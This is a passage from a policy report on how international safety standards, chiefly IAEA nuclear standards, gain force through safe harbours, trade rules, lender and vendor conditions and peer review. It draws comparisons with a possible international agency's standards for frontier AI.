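| Law | What following a standard earns | Could an agency's standard count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Authorities presume compliance | Only if European standards bodies adopt it and the Commission accepts it |
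| Texas AI act | Protection for some violations the company finds itself | Yes, if it is a recognised risk management framework |
| Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | A defence after correcting a violation | It could have, if comparable to the named frameworks |
| Colorado's 2026 act | No special defence | There is no provision for it |
| Ohio cybersecurity law | A defence to some damages claims | Not without an amendment |

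The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that only three European bodies can write harmonised standards, and that they do so at its request. The Commission checks whether the text reflects the law before giving it legal effect, according to its *General FAQ*. An agency's standard could still become a harmonised standard, because the European bodies often adopt international standards as their own. But an international standard may not fit European law. Although ISO published a management standard for AI in 2023, the European bodies wrote a separate one for the AI Act.

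The legal effect of these texts also attracts scrutiny. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how the European bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An agency whose texts protected companies from enforcement should expect similar demands.

Texas would be much easier, since a court could recognise the agency's standard without new legislation. The text would have to be a framework for managing risks, so a collection of technical tests might not qualify. But American state laws may be a poor foundation. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that sought to limit state AI laws and named Colorado's. The AI company xAI also sued to have the 2024 Colorado act declared unconstitutional, and the federal government joined the case, according to the law firm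 Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*.

Companies that want legal protection influence a state's decision to adopt a standard mainly by lobbying. A developer that faces vague duties in 30 countries would like all of them to accept the same evidence of compliance, and a government that wants the developer's investment may agree. AI companies have less reason to lobby for this where they face little liability.

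### Trade rules and AI services

The WTO presumptions would help a government that regulates AI in products. If a country required cars or medical devices that use AI to pass a safety test from an international standard, it could rely on Article 2.5 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade. The EU notified its draft AI Act to the WTO under that agreement in 2021. The tuna case suggests that an agency open to every WTO member could issue qualifying standards, but a club of invited AI safety institutes probably could not.

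But people mostly use frontier models over the internet, which trade law would generally treat as a service, and the agreement on technical barriers covers only products. The WTO's separate agreement on services has a weaker rule, in Article VI, for sectors that a country has agreed to open to foreign suppliers. When panels judge whether a country's technical requirements undermine that commitment, they must take account of the international standards the country applies, but the rule creates no presumption that a measure based on such a standard is lawful.

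A government that restricted a foreign chatbot could cite an agency's standard as evidence, but could not rely on a presumption that the restriction complied with trade law. It might prefer to argue that the restriction protected public order or national security, which the services agreement sometimes accepts as grounds for restrictions. Trade law is a much weaker reason to adopt a standard for frontier AI than for food.

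### Whether states would answer for AI accidents

Suppose criminals in one country use an AI model developed in another to shut down a hospital's computers. The government of the hospital's country might argue that the developer's home state failed to exercise due diligence, and the home state might reply that it had enforced the agency's standard. No international tribunal has decided such a case. The ICJ's recent decisions on due diligence mostly concern the environment, and governments disagree about how far a similar duty applies to harm done through computer networks. The claimant would also have to show that better regulation would have prevented the attack, which is difficult if the criminals could have used another model.

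The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s and China does not give it, so the states with the most important AI developers are also the hardest to bring before the court. Either could still be sued under a treaty that sends disputes to the court, but no such treaty governs frontier AI. Legal defence before international tribunals is therefore likely to be a weak reason for these two governments to adopt a standard, even though their adoption would matter most. It is a somewhat stronger reason for middle-sized countries that host AI companies and accept the court's jurisdiction.

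### The objection that safe harbours reward the minimum

Critics of safe harbours argue that they discourage companies from doing more than the standard requires, because further testing costs money and brings no additional legal protection. The problem is worse if the developer helped to write the standard, or if the drafters needed consensus and settled for what the least careful participant would accept.

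An example with invented numbers shows when this objection holds. A developer can do no testing, the minimum the standard sets, or thorough testing. In strong courts, victims always recover their losses. In weak courts, they recover them one time in five, perhaps because they cannot prove what went wrong inside the model. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Developer's total cost, strong courts | Developer's total cost, weak courts | Developer's total cost with a full safe harbour |
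|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 40 | 8 | 40 in strong courts, 8 in weak |
| Minimum | 5 | 20 | 25 | 9 | 5 |
| Thorough | 12 | 8 | 20 | 13.6 | 12 |

Without a safe harbour, a developer facing strong courts would choose thorough testing, which costs it 20 in total. A full safe harbour makes the minimum cheapest, so expected harm rises from 8 to 20. The critics are right in this case. But a developer facing weak courts would do no testing without the safe harbour. The protection gives it a reason to do the minimum, which reduces expected harm from 40 to 20.

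Defenders of safe harbours can also propose a presumption that victims can overcome. Suppose that strong courts reject the defence in half the cases where a company did only the minimum, but always accept it from a company that tested thoroughly. The minimum then costs the developer 15 and thorough testing costs 12, so it tests thoroughly. If weak courts also reject the defence half the time, the minimum costs 7, still less than the 8 for doing nothing. This design works better than a full safe harbour in strong courts and just as well in weak ones, but it depends on judges recognising inadequate testing. If strong courts rejected the defence in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, the developer would return to the minimum.

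Frontier AI probably has features of both situations. Victims may struggle to trace harm to a particular decision in training, which makes the courts less effective. A very large accident could also cost more than the developer owns, so the threat of a lawsuit would not fully deter it even if the courts worked well. Both are reasons for some reward for following a standard. They are also reasons for a government to enforce the standard directly, because a developer that expects to escape liability has little reason to seek protection from it.

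The conditions for protection also matter. The Texas provision rewards a company for finding its own violations, which is better than rewarding it for paperwork. Unlike Colorado's repealed defence, however, it does not expressly require the company to correct them. Texas also requires compliance with the most recent version of the NIST profile, whereas Ohio gives businesses a year to adapt when a cybersecurity framework changes. If AI time horizons kept growing tenfold a year, a one-year allowance would protect a developer for testing against the dangers of much less capable models.

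## Conditions set by vendors, lenders and insurers

A government that does not fear being sued may still need a loan, a reactor or foreign experts, and whoever supplies them can require it to follow a safety standard as a condition of the deal. The contract then makes the standard binding for that project.

### What the IAEA asks of states it helps

The IAEA requires governments that receive its technical assistance to apply its safety standards to the operations that use the assistance. This requirement is in Article II of the standard contract that a government signs beforehand, the *Revised Supplementary Agreement Concerning the Provision of Technical Assistance*. It also covers later revisions of the standards, so the government cannot choose which edition to follow, as it could if it copied an IAEA text into its own law.

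By November 2024, 146 states had signed the IAEA's technical assistance agreement, according to the IAEA (2024). Bangladesh signed in 1979, Türkiye in 1980 and the UAE in 1989, decades before any of them began building a nuclear power plant. The agreement covers only assistance received through the agency. If a hospital gets a radiotherapy machine this way, the government must apply the radiation standards to that machine, but the agreement does not cover a machine that another hospital bought itself. Disputes go to arbitration, which is a cumbersome way to resolve problems such as a badly shielded treatment room.

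Only states that ask for the agency's help have to accept this condition. South Korea and China, which both now export reactors, signed as recipients of assistance. The United States, Russia, France and Japan are not on the list.

### What an export bank requires

Reactors cost billions of dollars, so many buyers need credit from the seller's government. Export credit agencies lend money or guarantee loans so that foreign buyers can purchase their country's exports. The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM) will lend for up to 22 years after construction and cover up to 85 per cent of the export contract. For nuclear credits, EXIM requires compliance with IAEA safety standards and guides on the regulatory regime, siting, design, construction, commissioning and operation. This goes further than the IAEA, whose Safety Guides are only recommendations.

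Ex-Im Bank's *Nuclear Guidelines*, from the early 2000s, show how a bank can turn international safety standards into something its staff can check. The guidelines cited about a dozen IAEA standards by number. The bank used any IAEA peer review of the buyer's regulator to judge whether that regulator was independent and qualified. For upgrades to existing plants, it wanted the recommended safety measures "to the degree practical".

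The guidelines also contained an exception for American designs. If the US nuclear regulator had certified a standard reactor design, the bank asked for no further information about the safety guidelines behind it, except for major changes made to suit the site. The condition therefore fell mainly on the buyer, whose government had to show that its regulator met IAEA standards, while the seller could rely on its own country's approval. This may be sensible, because American certification is demanding.

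The US Export-Import Bank expects the buyer's government to join a nuclear liability convention, so the operator usually has to be insured. Nuclear insurers send their own engineers to inspect plants and can refuse cover, which gives them some influence over an operator but much less over the text of a country's regulations.

### Development banks return to nuclear power

Until recently, poorer countries could not get reactor finance from the World Bank. It has made only one nuclear loan, of $40 million in 1959 for the Garigliano plant in Italy, and it formally banned such lending in 2013, according to Nuclear News' *World Bank and IAEA partnership at one year* (2026). In June 2025 the bank lifted the ban and signed an agreement with the IAEA. The World Bank (2025) said the agency would help it build nuclear expertise, extend the lives of existing reactors and speed up the development of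 small ones.

In January 2026 the two organisations held a workshop in Vienna with several other development banks. A World Bank energy specialist said there that the bank wanted to be able to finance nuclear projects "aligned with IAEA standards", Nuclear Engineering International reported. Participants also discussed policy-based loans, which lenders pay out when a government makes agreed reforms. Such a loan could reward a government for writing safety commitments into national law, which would cover every plant in the country rather than the single project covered by EXIM's condition.

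The Asian Development Bank has gone furthest in stating its terms. It lifted its own ban on financing nuclear power in November 2025 and signed an agreement with the IAEA the next day. *Exploring Nuclear Energy* (Iwasaki, 2026), a presentation by one of the bank's directors general, lists "full compliance" with the IAEA's 19 infrastructure issues as a condition of finance. The issues are a planning checklist for countries that want nuclear power, and they overlap with the safety standards but are not the same. The checklist doesn't define full compliance, so the bank will have to decide what it means. The bank will initially pay only for training and building institutions.

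Political support for this lending is growing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told American lawmakers that the World Bank's president had made nuclear finance a priority, according to IANS's *Ajay Banga makes nuclear energy World Bank priority* (2026). The Inter-American Development Bank signed its own agreement with the IAEA in September, according to World Nuclear News' *Inter-American Development Bank and IAEA sign nuclear energy MoU* (2026). But in July 2026 the Garigliano loan was still the World Bank's only loan for a nuclear plant, although the bank was in exploratory talks with Eskom, South Africa's state power company. It is therefore unclear how strictly the development banks will apply IAEA standards, and banks under pressure to lend may apply them flexibly.

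### What the reactor vendors promised

In September 2011 the leading reactor vendors adopted a common code for their exports. The signatories came from Canada, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, *World's leading nuclear power companies adopt principles of conduct*, 2011). Carnegie, a research organisation in Washington, ran the drafting, which took three years. World Nuclear News' *Reactor vendors sign up to code* noted that neither governments nor the IAEA oversaw the work. No Chinese company signed, although China was already building reactors in Pakistan.

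In the 2015 version of the *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct*, vendors promise to design plants in accordance with the IAEA's Safety Requirements and to give due consideration to its Guides. Before signing a contract, they are also supposed to make a "reasonable judgment" that the customer's government has the laws and regulator it needs, or is developing them along the lines of the IAEA's guide for new nuclear programmes. The government can supply the evidence through a self-assessment or an outside review.

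The principles create no legal duty, and they rely on vendors to judge the same governments they want to sell to. A vendor that turned down an unprepared government would risk losing the contract to a competitor. A shared code is meant to reduce that risk, but the principles include no penalty for companies that ignore them.

Under the principles, a customer state should belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety or have indicated that it will join before the plant operates. Energy Daily's *Nuclear plant firms adopt landmark code of conduct* took this to rule out Iran. In November 2014 Russia contracted to build two more reactors there, although Iran had not joined the convention. The sale need not have broken the principles, because an expression of intent to join would have satisfied them.

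The vendors' commitment on design is probably more effective than their promise to assess customers. A company that sells the same reactor in several countries wants every regulator to accept it, and designing to the IAEA's requirements helps, so it would have reason to do this even without a code. The buyer then receives a plant built to those requirements even if its own regulations are limited.

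### Ukraine's loans, 2000 to 2020

Ukraine shows how such conditions work over time. In 1995 it agreed with the G7 countries and the European Commission to close the Chernobyl plant, whose other reactors had kept running after the 1986 accident. It wanted help finishing two reactors, Khmelnitsky 2 and Rivne 4, to replace the lost electricity. The European Commission describes the aim as completing them to an acceptable level of safety in accordance with IAEA recommendations.

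In December 2000 the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which governments own and which lends mainly in former communist countries, approved $215 million towards a total cost of $1.48 billion. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body, was to lend $585 million. Western export credit agencies and Russia would provide much of the rest. Nuclear Engineering International listed the main conditions:

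- Ukraine had to close Chernobyl permanently.
- Foreign nuclear regulators had to confirm that Ukraine's regulator had the independence and resources to hold plants to Western safety standards.
- The International Monetary Fund had to extend its lending programme.
- The other lenders had to commit their money.

The bank's shareholders were not all convinced. Those holding 28.5 per cent of the votes abstained and another 7.8 per cent voted against.

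Ukraine closed the last Chernobyl reactor that month. In November 2001 the EBRD's president, Jean Lemierre, declared that all four conditions had been met (RFE/RL, 2001). Ukraine had to meet about 30 more before the bank would pay out any money, including a plan to privatise electricity distributors and a fund for dismantling old reactors.

The Ukrainian government then rejected the terms. According to Nuclear Engineering International, President Leonid Kuchma objected mainly to raising electricity tariffs by about 30 per cent, and an election was months away. His administration also argued that the package was almost three times what the work required. Nobody in the government publicly objected to an independent regulator, but the dispute did involve safety, because the two sides disagreed about how much upgrading the reactors needed.

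Russia offered to finance the reactors instead. Its credit line was barely half of the $1.5 billion the EBRD considered necessary, as Modern Power Systems pointed out, but Russia did not require the tariff increase. Energoatom, the state nuclear company, finished both units itself in 2004.

The Western lenders again offered money that year, but much less, and for safety work after start-up. The EBRD lent $42 million and the European Commission planned to lend $83 million, according to Global Trade Review's *Nuclear safety loan for Ukraine*. The conditions again included steps to protect the regulator's independence. Ukraine also had to upgrade its 13 other reactors and arrange proper accident insurance.

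Bankwatch (2012), a network of environmental groups that monitors public lenders, later wrote to the EBRD about the results. Ukraine had carried out a modernisation programme and increased its liability insurance. But the regulator's 2012 budget was 28.7 per cent below what it needed, and a presidential decree had required staff cuts of at least 30 per cent. That left 260 people to oversee 15 working reactors, uranium mines and the Chernobyl site. Electricity tariffs still did not cover the cost of safety upgrades. Bankwatch opposes nuclear power and wanted to stop the next loan, so it had reason to stress the failures. But the budget shortfall figure came from the regulator, and a joint European, IAEA and Ukrainian review in 2010 had also found that plants did not fully comply in areas such as earthquake resistance.

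The EBRD nevertheless lent again in March 2013, approving €300 million for a €1.4 billion programme at all 15 of Ukraine's reactors, and Euratom matched the loan. The programme was meant to bring the plants into line with international standards, including the IAEA's, through up to 87 safety measures depending on the type of reactor, according to Reiserer, in *EBRD contributes to safety of Ukraine's nuclear power stations*. It was also meant to strengthen the regulator's independence and funding. Energoatom was due to finish by the end of 2017, but the government moved the deadline to 2020 and then to the end of 2023, Interfax-Ukraine reported.

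In January 2016 the same campaigners complained that Ukraine was disregarding the loan conditions. Bankwatch's *Ukraine Nuclear Safety Upgrade Programme* (2016) objected that a regulator without real independence had just extended the life of the South Ukraine 2 reactor while the most important upgrades were behind schedule. It also accused the government of postponing the programme's deadline without telling the lenders.

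During 2016 the regulator came under the effective control of Energoatom, the company it was supposed to regulate, according to World Nuclear News' *Ukraine passes bill to secure Euratom loan*. Parliament passed a law restoring the regulator's independence in May 2020. Prime Minister Denys Shmyhal said that this independence was a condition of Ukraine's guarantee for the Euratom loan and that the law would give Energoatom access to the remaining €200 million, according to Ukrinform's *Law on nuclear energy safety*. Two months later the company received €100 million, according to UBN's *Energoatom, Ukraine's state nuclear power company, has received a €100 million tranche* (2020).

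This is a very clear case of commercial pressure. The government named the condition, parliament passed the law and the money arrived. But lenders had been asking for an independent regulator since 2000, and they got the law only when a large sum had yet to be paid out. The European Commission dates Euratom's payments to between 2017 and December 2021, so Euratom appears to have paid the first €100 million while Energoatom controlled the regulator. That must have made the condition look less serious.

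Ukraine also had a reason besides the loan to pass the law: its energy partnership with the EU, which it hoped to join, required the regulator to be independent. Russia's full-scale invasion began two months after the lenders made their last payment, so nobody can tell whether the regulator would have kept its independence in peacetime once the lenders had nothing left to withhold.

### Whether adoption under such terms is voluntary

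A lender that offers a conditional loan gives a government an option it did not have before, and the government can refuse, as Ukraine did in 2001. On this view, adopting a safety standard in exchange for a loan is as voluntary as paying for a purchase.

A poor country may have no acceptable alternative to a loan with safety conditions. How much a lender can demand depends on the government's other options. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reactor is worth 100 to a government. One lender charges 40 in interest and attaches safety conditions that cost 10 to meet, which leaves the government with 50. Another charges 55 and attaches no conditions, which leaves 45, so the government takes the first loan. The first lender can impose conditions costing up to 15, the difference between the two interest charges. Without the second lender, the limit would be 60, the reactor's value minus the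 first lender's interest.

Development banks are now making their terms harder to refuse, perhaps without intending to. Iwasaki describes a joint platform, launched in April 2026, through which the World Bank, the EBRD, the Asian Development Bank and others plan to align their approaches to nuclear projects. Alignment would spare borrowers from meeting several different sets of requirements, but a government unhappy with one bank's terms would probably find the same terms at the others.

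Some officials in a borrowing country may welcome the condition, as James Vreeland argued about IMF loans. A Ukrainian inspector had good reason to welcome a rule that freed the regulator from Energoatom, and could point to the €200 million when arguing for it. If the government in the example valued an independent regulator at 5 for its own sake, the first lender could impose conditions costing 20 rather than 15. Adoption may therefore be more voluntary for some parts of a government than for others. Inspectors may have chosen the standard freely while the finance ministry accepted it for the money.

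### Finance from outside the OECD rules

The second lender in the example resembles Russia or China. Most Western export credit agencies follow an arrangement that sets minimum interest rates and maximum repayment periods, agreed among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *Nuclear Export Financing Today and Tomorrow* (Ahn, Walter and colleagues, 2023) notes that Russia and China are not bound by it and can offer cheaper or longer loans. The paper was written for Third Way, a think tank that wants more American nuclear exports, which gave its writers reason to stress the advantages of foreign rivals, but the difference in rules is real. If a loan without conditions is also cheaper, a Western lender can demand only what the borrower already wants.

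The OECD arrangement governs the price of credit, not reactor safety, so a state that borrows outside it doesn't necessarily avoid IAEA standards. Türkiye, Belarus and Bangladesh all relied on Russian finance for their first plants, yet they built international standards into their licensing rules without any Western lender requiring it.

These three countries adopted IAEA standards even though they had avoided Western banks' conditions, which is strong evidence against the idea that newcomers adopt the standards mainly because those banks insist. Western conditions may matter more for steps that a government would rather avoid, such as giving up control over its regulator or charging voters more for electricity.

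### What states need from AI suppliers

Countries that rely on foreign AI need several things from abroad, and how long a supplier's influence lasts varies a lot.

| What a state needs | Who can withhold it | What happens if the supplier stops |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | The US government, through export licences | Installed chips keep working, but the country cannot add to them |
| Cloud computing | The cloud company or its home government | Access can end at once |
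| A model that its developer hosts | The developer or its home government | Access can end at once |
| A model that users can download | Nobody, after the download | The copy keeps working, without updates |
| Finance for data centres | Banks, investors and development lenders | The country loses only the money not yet paid out |
| Insurance | Insurers | Cover ends, usually at the next renewal |

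A supplier of cloud computing or hosted models has a stronger position than Ukraine's lenders had, because its influence does not end with a final payment. It can also see some of what its customers do, whereas a bank that has financed a data centre has to send someone to inspect it.

In 2025 and 2026 the conditions on chip exports were mostly about security. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip exports to most countries and given larger allowances to data-centre operators that met detailed security requirements. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips if they met security and reporting requirements. These conditions again serve to keep chips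 out of China and do not require anyone to test what a model trained on the chips can do.

The United States could add a safety condition to its existing framework for financing AI exports. An executive order of July 2025 created a programme to export complete packages of chips, models and applications, with support from federal lenders. The packages must include measures for the security and cybersecurity of AI systems, but the order does not mention any international safety standard. EXIM could make such a standard a condition of its support, as it did for reactors, if a suitable one existed and the US government wanted buyers to follow it.

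Private lenders would find this harder. A bank that finances a data centre cares about its electricity supply and whether tenants will pay the rent. Many banks apply environmental and social standards from the World Bank Group's private-sector arm to large projects, and EXIM applies them to reactors too. These standards cover matters such as working conditions and pollution, which an inspector can check at the site. But the AI models running in a data centre may change every few months, and the borrower may have no right to examine them.

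Insurers are the private parties most likely to ask about the models themselves, because they pay when something goes wrong. So far many have preferred to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. A few others have chosen to cover the risk. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup launched in 2025, wrote its own standard for AI agents and links insurance to audits against it.

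That startup's approach comes closest to how a safety standard could become a condition of insurance, but its customer is a company, not a state. A government might adopt the same standard to help its companies get cover more easily, although those companies could also follow it without government action. Insurers also have little past data for setting premiums for a very large AI accident. For nuclear accidents, governments deal with this problem by limiting the operator's liability or promising public money above a certain amount, and they could ask operators to meet safety standards in return.

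### Export controls as levers

Export controls give governments more direct power than banks or insurers have. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, mainly to slow Chinese military and AI development. The restrictions have since become partly a matter of trade. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it possible to sell China the H200, a powerful but no longer leading Nvidia chip, subject to testing in the United States and checks on who would use the chips. President Trump had already announced that the government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. Export controls are a poor foundation for a safety rule if a government will relax them for a share of the revenue.

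Controls can also apply to models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. States that depend on American models can therefore lose access for reasons they have no say in. Washington could also make access conditional on almost anything, including an agency's standard, but the administration has instead built its own framework and refused to release information about it.

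China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). China's commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one aim, so a safety condition would fit the draft's stated purpose. For example, a licensing officer could ask whether the buyer's country requires tests before deployment. But foreign users could still download models that Chinese companies have already published, because the draft exempts public technology.

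Downloadable models make it easier for countries to avoid a supplier's safety conditions in AI than in nuclear power. A country that turned down the EBRD still had to negotiate with Russia, sign a contract and rely on Russian engineers for years. A ministry that dislikes an American company's terms can download a capable Chinese model in an afternoon without taking on obligations to anyone. It would still need chips to run the model, though far fewer than it would need to train one. If the American and Chinese suppliers agreed on a common safety condition, that condition would be harder to avoid with future models. But while they compete for customers, each has a reason to set looser conditions than the other.

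The United States might still attach a standard to its exports for its own protection. The reactor vendors wrote in their principles that a harmful event at one plant could count as a harmful event everywhere, because an accident abroad would damage their business at home. An American developer would have a similar problem if a careless foreign operator let criminals use its model. Suppliers would therefore be most likely to want a standard on theft and misuse by customers, which would cover little of what happens while the supplier trains the model.

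### Who could set conditions for the suppliers

The most dangerous mistakes in frontier AI may happen at the developer, before any customer is involved, and the leading developers are American and Chinese. Neither country's government needs a development loan or technical assistance from an AI agency. The nuclear precedent is discouraging, since the IAEA's assistance agreement binds 146 states but not the United States or Russia, and EXIM relied on the American regulator's assurance when it accepted an American design.

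Russia was briefly an exception. In 1995, during an economic crisis, it accepted a grant from an EBRD-managed fund for safety work at its older reactors. A supplier can thus become dependent on others, but plans for influencing the United States or China should not rely on an economic collapse there.

The United States and China both depend on foreign companies for parts of their AI industries. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the specialised memory. In principle, the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could require the United States to apply an international standard in return for continued supply. But all three rely on the United States for their defence, so they are unlikely to press it hard. The Dutch government has restricted ASML's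 sales to China at American urging.

The United States and China have some power over each other. In October 2025 China announced broad new export controls on rare earths, metals that chipmakers and many other manufacturers need, and suspended them a month later as part of a trade truce. Each country could use this power to demand that the other's developers follow a common safety standard, but so far both have used it to bargain over tariffs and technology.

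The remaining possibility is that large customers impose a standard on AI developers. A developer that wants to sell in the European Union has to accept European law, and governments that bought AI services together could write an agency's standard into their contracts. The standard would then apply to the product without any decision by the supplier's government, just as IAEA requirements do when vendors promise to design reactors to them. The buyers would need the right to inspect tests done before release, and they would have to be willing to do without the model if the developer refused.

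## Pressure from peer review

In a peer review, foreign regulators visit a country to review its regulator's work. They read documents, ask questions and write a report, but unlike a lender, they cannot withhold money until the government changes its rules. Governments still spend months or years preparing for these visits, and some change their laws afterwards.

The IAEA's main service of this kind is the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), in which experts from other states assess a national regulator against the IAEA safety standards. It began in 2006 and combined several narrower reviews. A state has to ask for it.

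### One mission from start to finish

Türkiye asked for its review in February 2020. According to the IAEA mission report, the team's Swiss leader and Pakistani deputy leader met Turkish officials in Ankara in May 2022 to agree on what the review would cover. The Turkish regulator assessed itself against the IAEA standards and drafted an action plan for the weaknesses it found. It sent the results to the reviewers in July, two months before the visit.

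The team spent twelve days in Türkiye that September. The reviewers interviewed managers and staff, met two deputy ministers, watched Turkish inspectors at work, and visited places including the Akkuyu building site, a research reactor and a radiotherapy centre. On the last day the team leader presented the results and the IAEA issued a press release.

For each finding in an IRRS report, the reviewers describe what they observed, quote the relevant IAEA text, and then make a recommendation or suggestion or record a good practice. A recommendation generally means that the country does not fully meet a requirement, while a suggestion proposes an improvement. In Türkiye, for example, the reviewers observed that no document set out a national safety policy based on the IAEA's fundamental principles. They quoted three passages from the IAEA's requirements for governments and recommended that the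 government write such a document.

The host receives the final report about three months after the visit. It can ask the IAEA to keep the report confidential, but many hosts publish it. Lithuania, which had wanted these missions to be compulsory, hosted one in May 2026, and its regulator released the report on 20 July (VATESI's *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026)).

The IAEA encourages states to invite a smaller team back after about two years to check each recommendation, but the gap varies. Belgium's follow-up took place in March 2026, three years after its main mission (Dalton, 2026, *IAEA Praises Belgium's Commitment To Nuclear And Radiation Safety*).

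### Why reviews lead regulators to adopt the text

A regulator that expects to be reviewed against the IAEA's Safety Requirements has good reason to base its rules on them. If its regulations follow the requirements, it can answer most of the self-assessment by citing the matching articles. A regulator that has developed its own rules has to show that they achieve the same thing, to reviewers who visit for less than two weeks. The IRRS accepts different national approaches, but showing that they are equivalent takes staff time. The IAEA lists promoting the use of its Safety Requirements among the objectives of a mission.

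The UAE received credit simply for adopting IAEA standards. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011) lists the regulator's extensive use of the standards, and the legal duty behind it, as a good practice, although the country had no reactor yet and nobody could judge how well the rules worked. The regulator had even compared itself with the IAEA's guide for new nuclear programmes before the agency published the final version. This was sensible for a country building its first plant, but it is also what a regulator would do to prepare for a review.

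An earlier IAEA team reviewed the UAE's control of radiation sources in 2006. It found that a 2002 law named five regulatory bodies without clearly defining their roles and did not cover government users of radiation. The nuclear law of 2009 merged the five bodies into one regulator, and the 2011 team acknowledged the country's efforts to address the earlier recommendations. The UAE needed a nuclear law anyway to buy reactors, so the 2006 findings probably influenced the law's content more than the decision to pass it.

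Türkiye issued a new nuclear law in March 2022 because the Constitutional Court had ruled on the 2018 decree that created the regulator, and the government needed to replace that decree. The reviewers arrived six months after the law was issued. Their visit may have hurried the work along, but the case is weaker evidence for the effect of peer review than its timing suggests.

The self-assessment may have done more than the visit. Turkish officials had written in their action plan that the law gave the public no say in regulatory decisions, and the reviewers then made the same point. An official who wants a reform can put it in the self-assessment and expect foreign experts to repeat it to the government.

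Reviews of regulators promote some IAEA standards much more than others. The main findings in both countries concerned national policy, staffing, emergency roles and the regulator's own procedures. Reviewers who focus on these matters put little pressure on a country to adopt standards such as the IAEA's guide on protecting coastal plants from floods.

### Review meetings under the Convention on Nuclear Safety

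Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety also review each other, normally every three years, and for them this is a treaty obligation. Each party writes a report on its nuclear safety, answers written questions from the others and discusses the report at a meeting in Vienna.

The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) describes how this worked at the April 2026 meeting. The parties had submitted 5,481 written questions, and only 79 went unanswered. They then met in seven groups, each with some countries that had large nuclear programmes and some that had none. Each group agreed by consensus on a report about every member. Together the groups recorded 229 points of praise (22 good practices and 207 areas of good performance) and 221 points of criticism (164 challenges and 57 suggestions).

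Participation was uneven. Of the 98 parties, 11 did not attend, 13 submitted no national report and 33 asked no written questions. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, so their missing reports matter less. But Bangladesh, which was building its first plant, was one of three parties that did not answer the questions they received. Iran, which has an operating power reactor, was still not a party.

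National reports for these meetings are supposed to describe what the country has done about the findings of peer review missions and earlier meetings. A government that ignores an IRRS recommendation may therefore have to explain itself to many more regulators than those who made it.

The convention does not oblige its parties to follow IAEA safety standards. But in 2015, after rejecting Switzerland's amendment, the parties adopted a non-binding declaration. Under its third principle, national rules "are to take into account the relevant IAEA Safety Standards" throughout a plant's lifetime (IAEA's *Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety* (2015)). The parties also decided that their next review meeting would examine which technical criteria and standards each country had incorporated into its rules.

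The 2015 declaration thus uses a binding duty to report to collect information about non-binding standards. Its wording is weak, because a regulator that reads an IAEA standard and rejects it has still taken it into account. That weakness made agreement possible. Hans Wanner, head of the Swiss regulator, said that domestic reasons would have kept too many countries from ratifying the amendment, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change*. The Russian Foreign Ministry welcomed the fact that the convention remained intact. At the 2026 meeting, the parties recalled their commitment to the principles and found that national reports continued to align with them.

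### How much of the advice governments follow

The IAEA carried out more than eighty IRRS missions between 2006 and 2016, according to its *IRRS Worldwide*. Some were follow-ups, so considerably fewer countries hosted one. The agency had 168 member states in 2016, so at least about half had never hosted a mission. Most of those have no power reactors. The United States, Russia, China and India have all hosted one. North Korea has reactors but left the IAEA in 1994.

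Since 2009, European Union law has required member states to invite an international peer review of their nuclear regulation at least every ten years. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) is the obvious way to comply, although the law does not name it.

States and operators appear to act on most of the advice. At Spain's follow-up, reviewers found that it had adequately addressed 12 recommendations and 20 suggestions from 2018 (Nuclear Engineering International's *Spain advances nuclear safety framework*). The IAEA has also published totals for two related services. In reviews of research reactors, operators had implemented or made significant progress on about 90 per cent of recommendations by the follow-up (IAEA's *Safety improvements found after follow-up INSARR missions (2010-2020)*). In reviews of how companies run nuclear power plants,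 the figure was over 95 per cent (World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews*).

There are several reasons to discount these figures. They combine finished work with work in progress, and IRRS teams close some findings before the work is done because they are confident the country will finish it. Reviewers may also recommend things the host already planned to do. A country that has ignored its reviewers also has little reason to invite them back.

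An invented example shows how much this last problem could matter. Ten countries each receive 20 recommendations. Six carry out 18 each and invite a follow-up, while the other four carry out 5 each and don't invite one. The follow-up reports would show that countries had carried out 90 per cent of the advice, although the share for all ten would be 64 per cent. The problem should be smaller for power plants, where a follow-up is a standard part of the review.

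### Japan in 2007

Japan is the best-known example of a country that hosted a mission but did not invite the reviewers back. In June 2007 ten experts from nine countries spent six days reviewing its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). Their report, the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), touched on several weaknesses that became notorious after the Fukushima accident in March 2011.

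NISA, Japan's nuclear regulator, belonged to the economics ministry, which also promoted nuclear energy. The reviewers concluded that NISA was "effectively independent" and suggested only that Japanese law could make this clearer in future.

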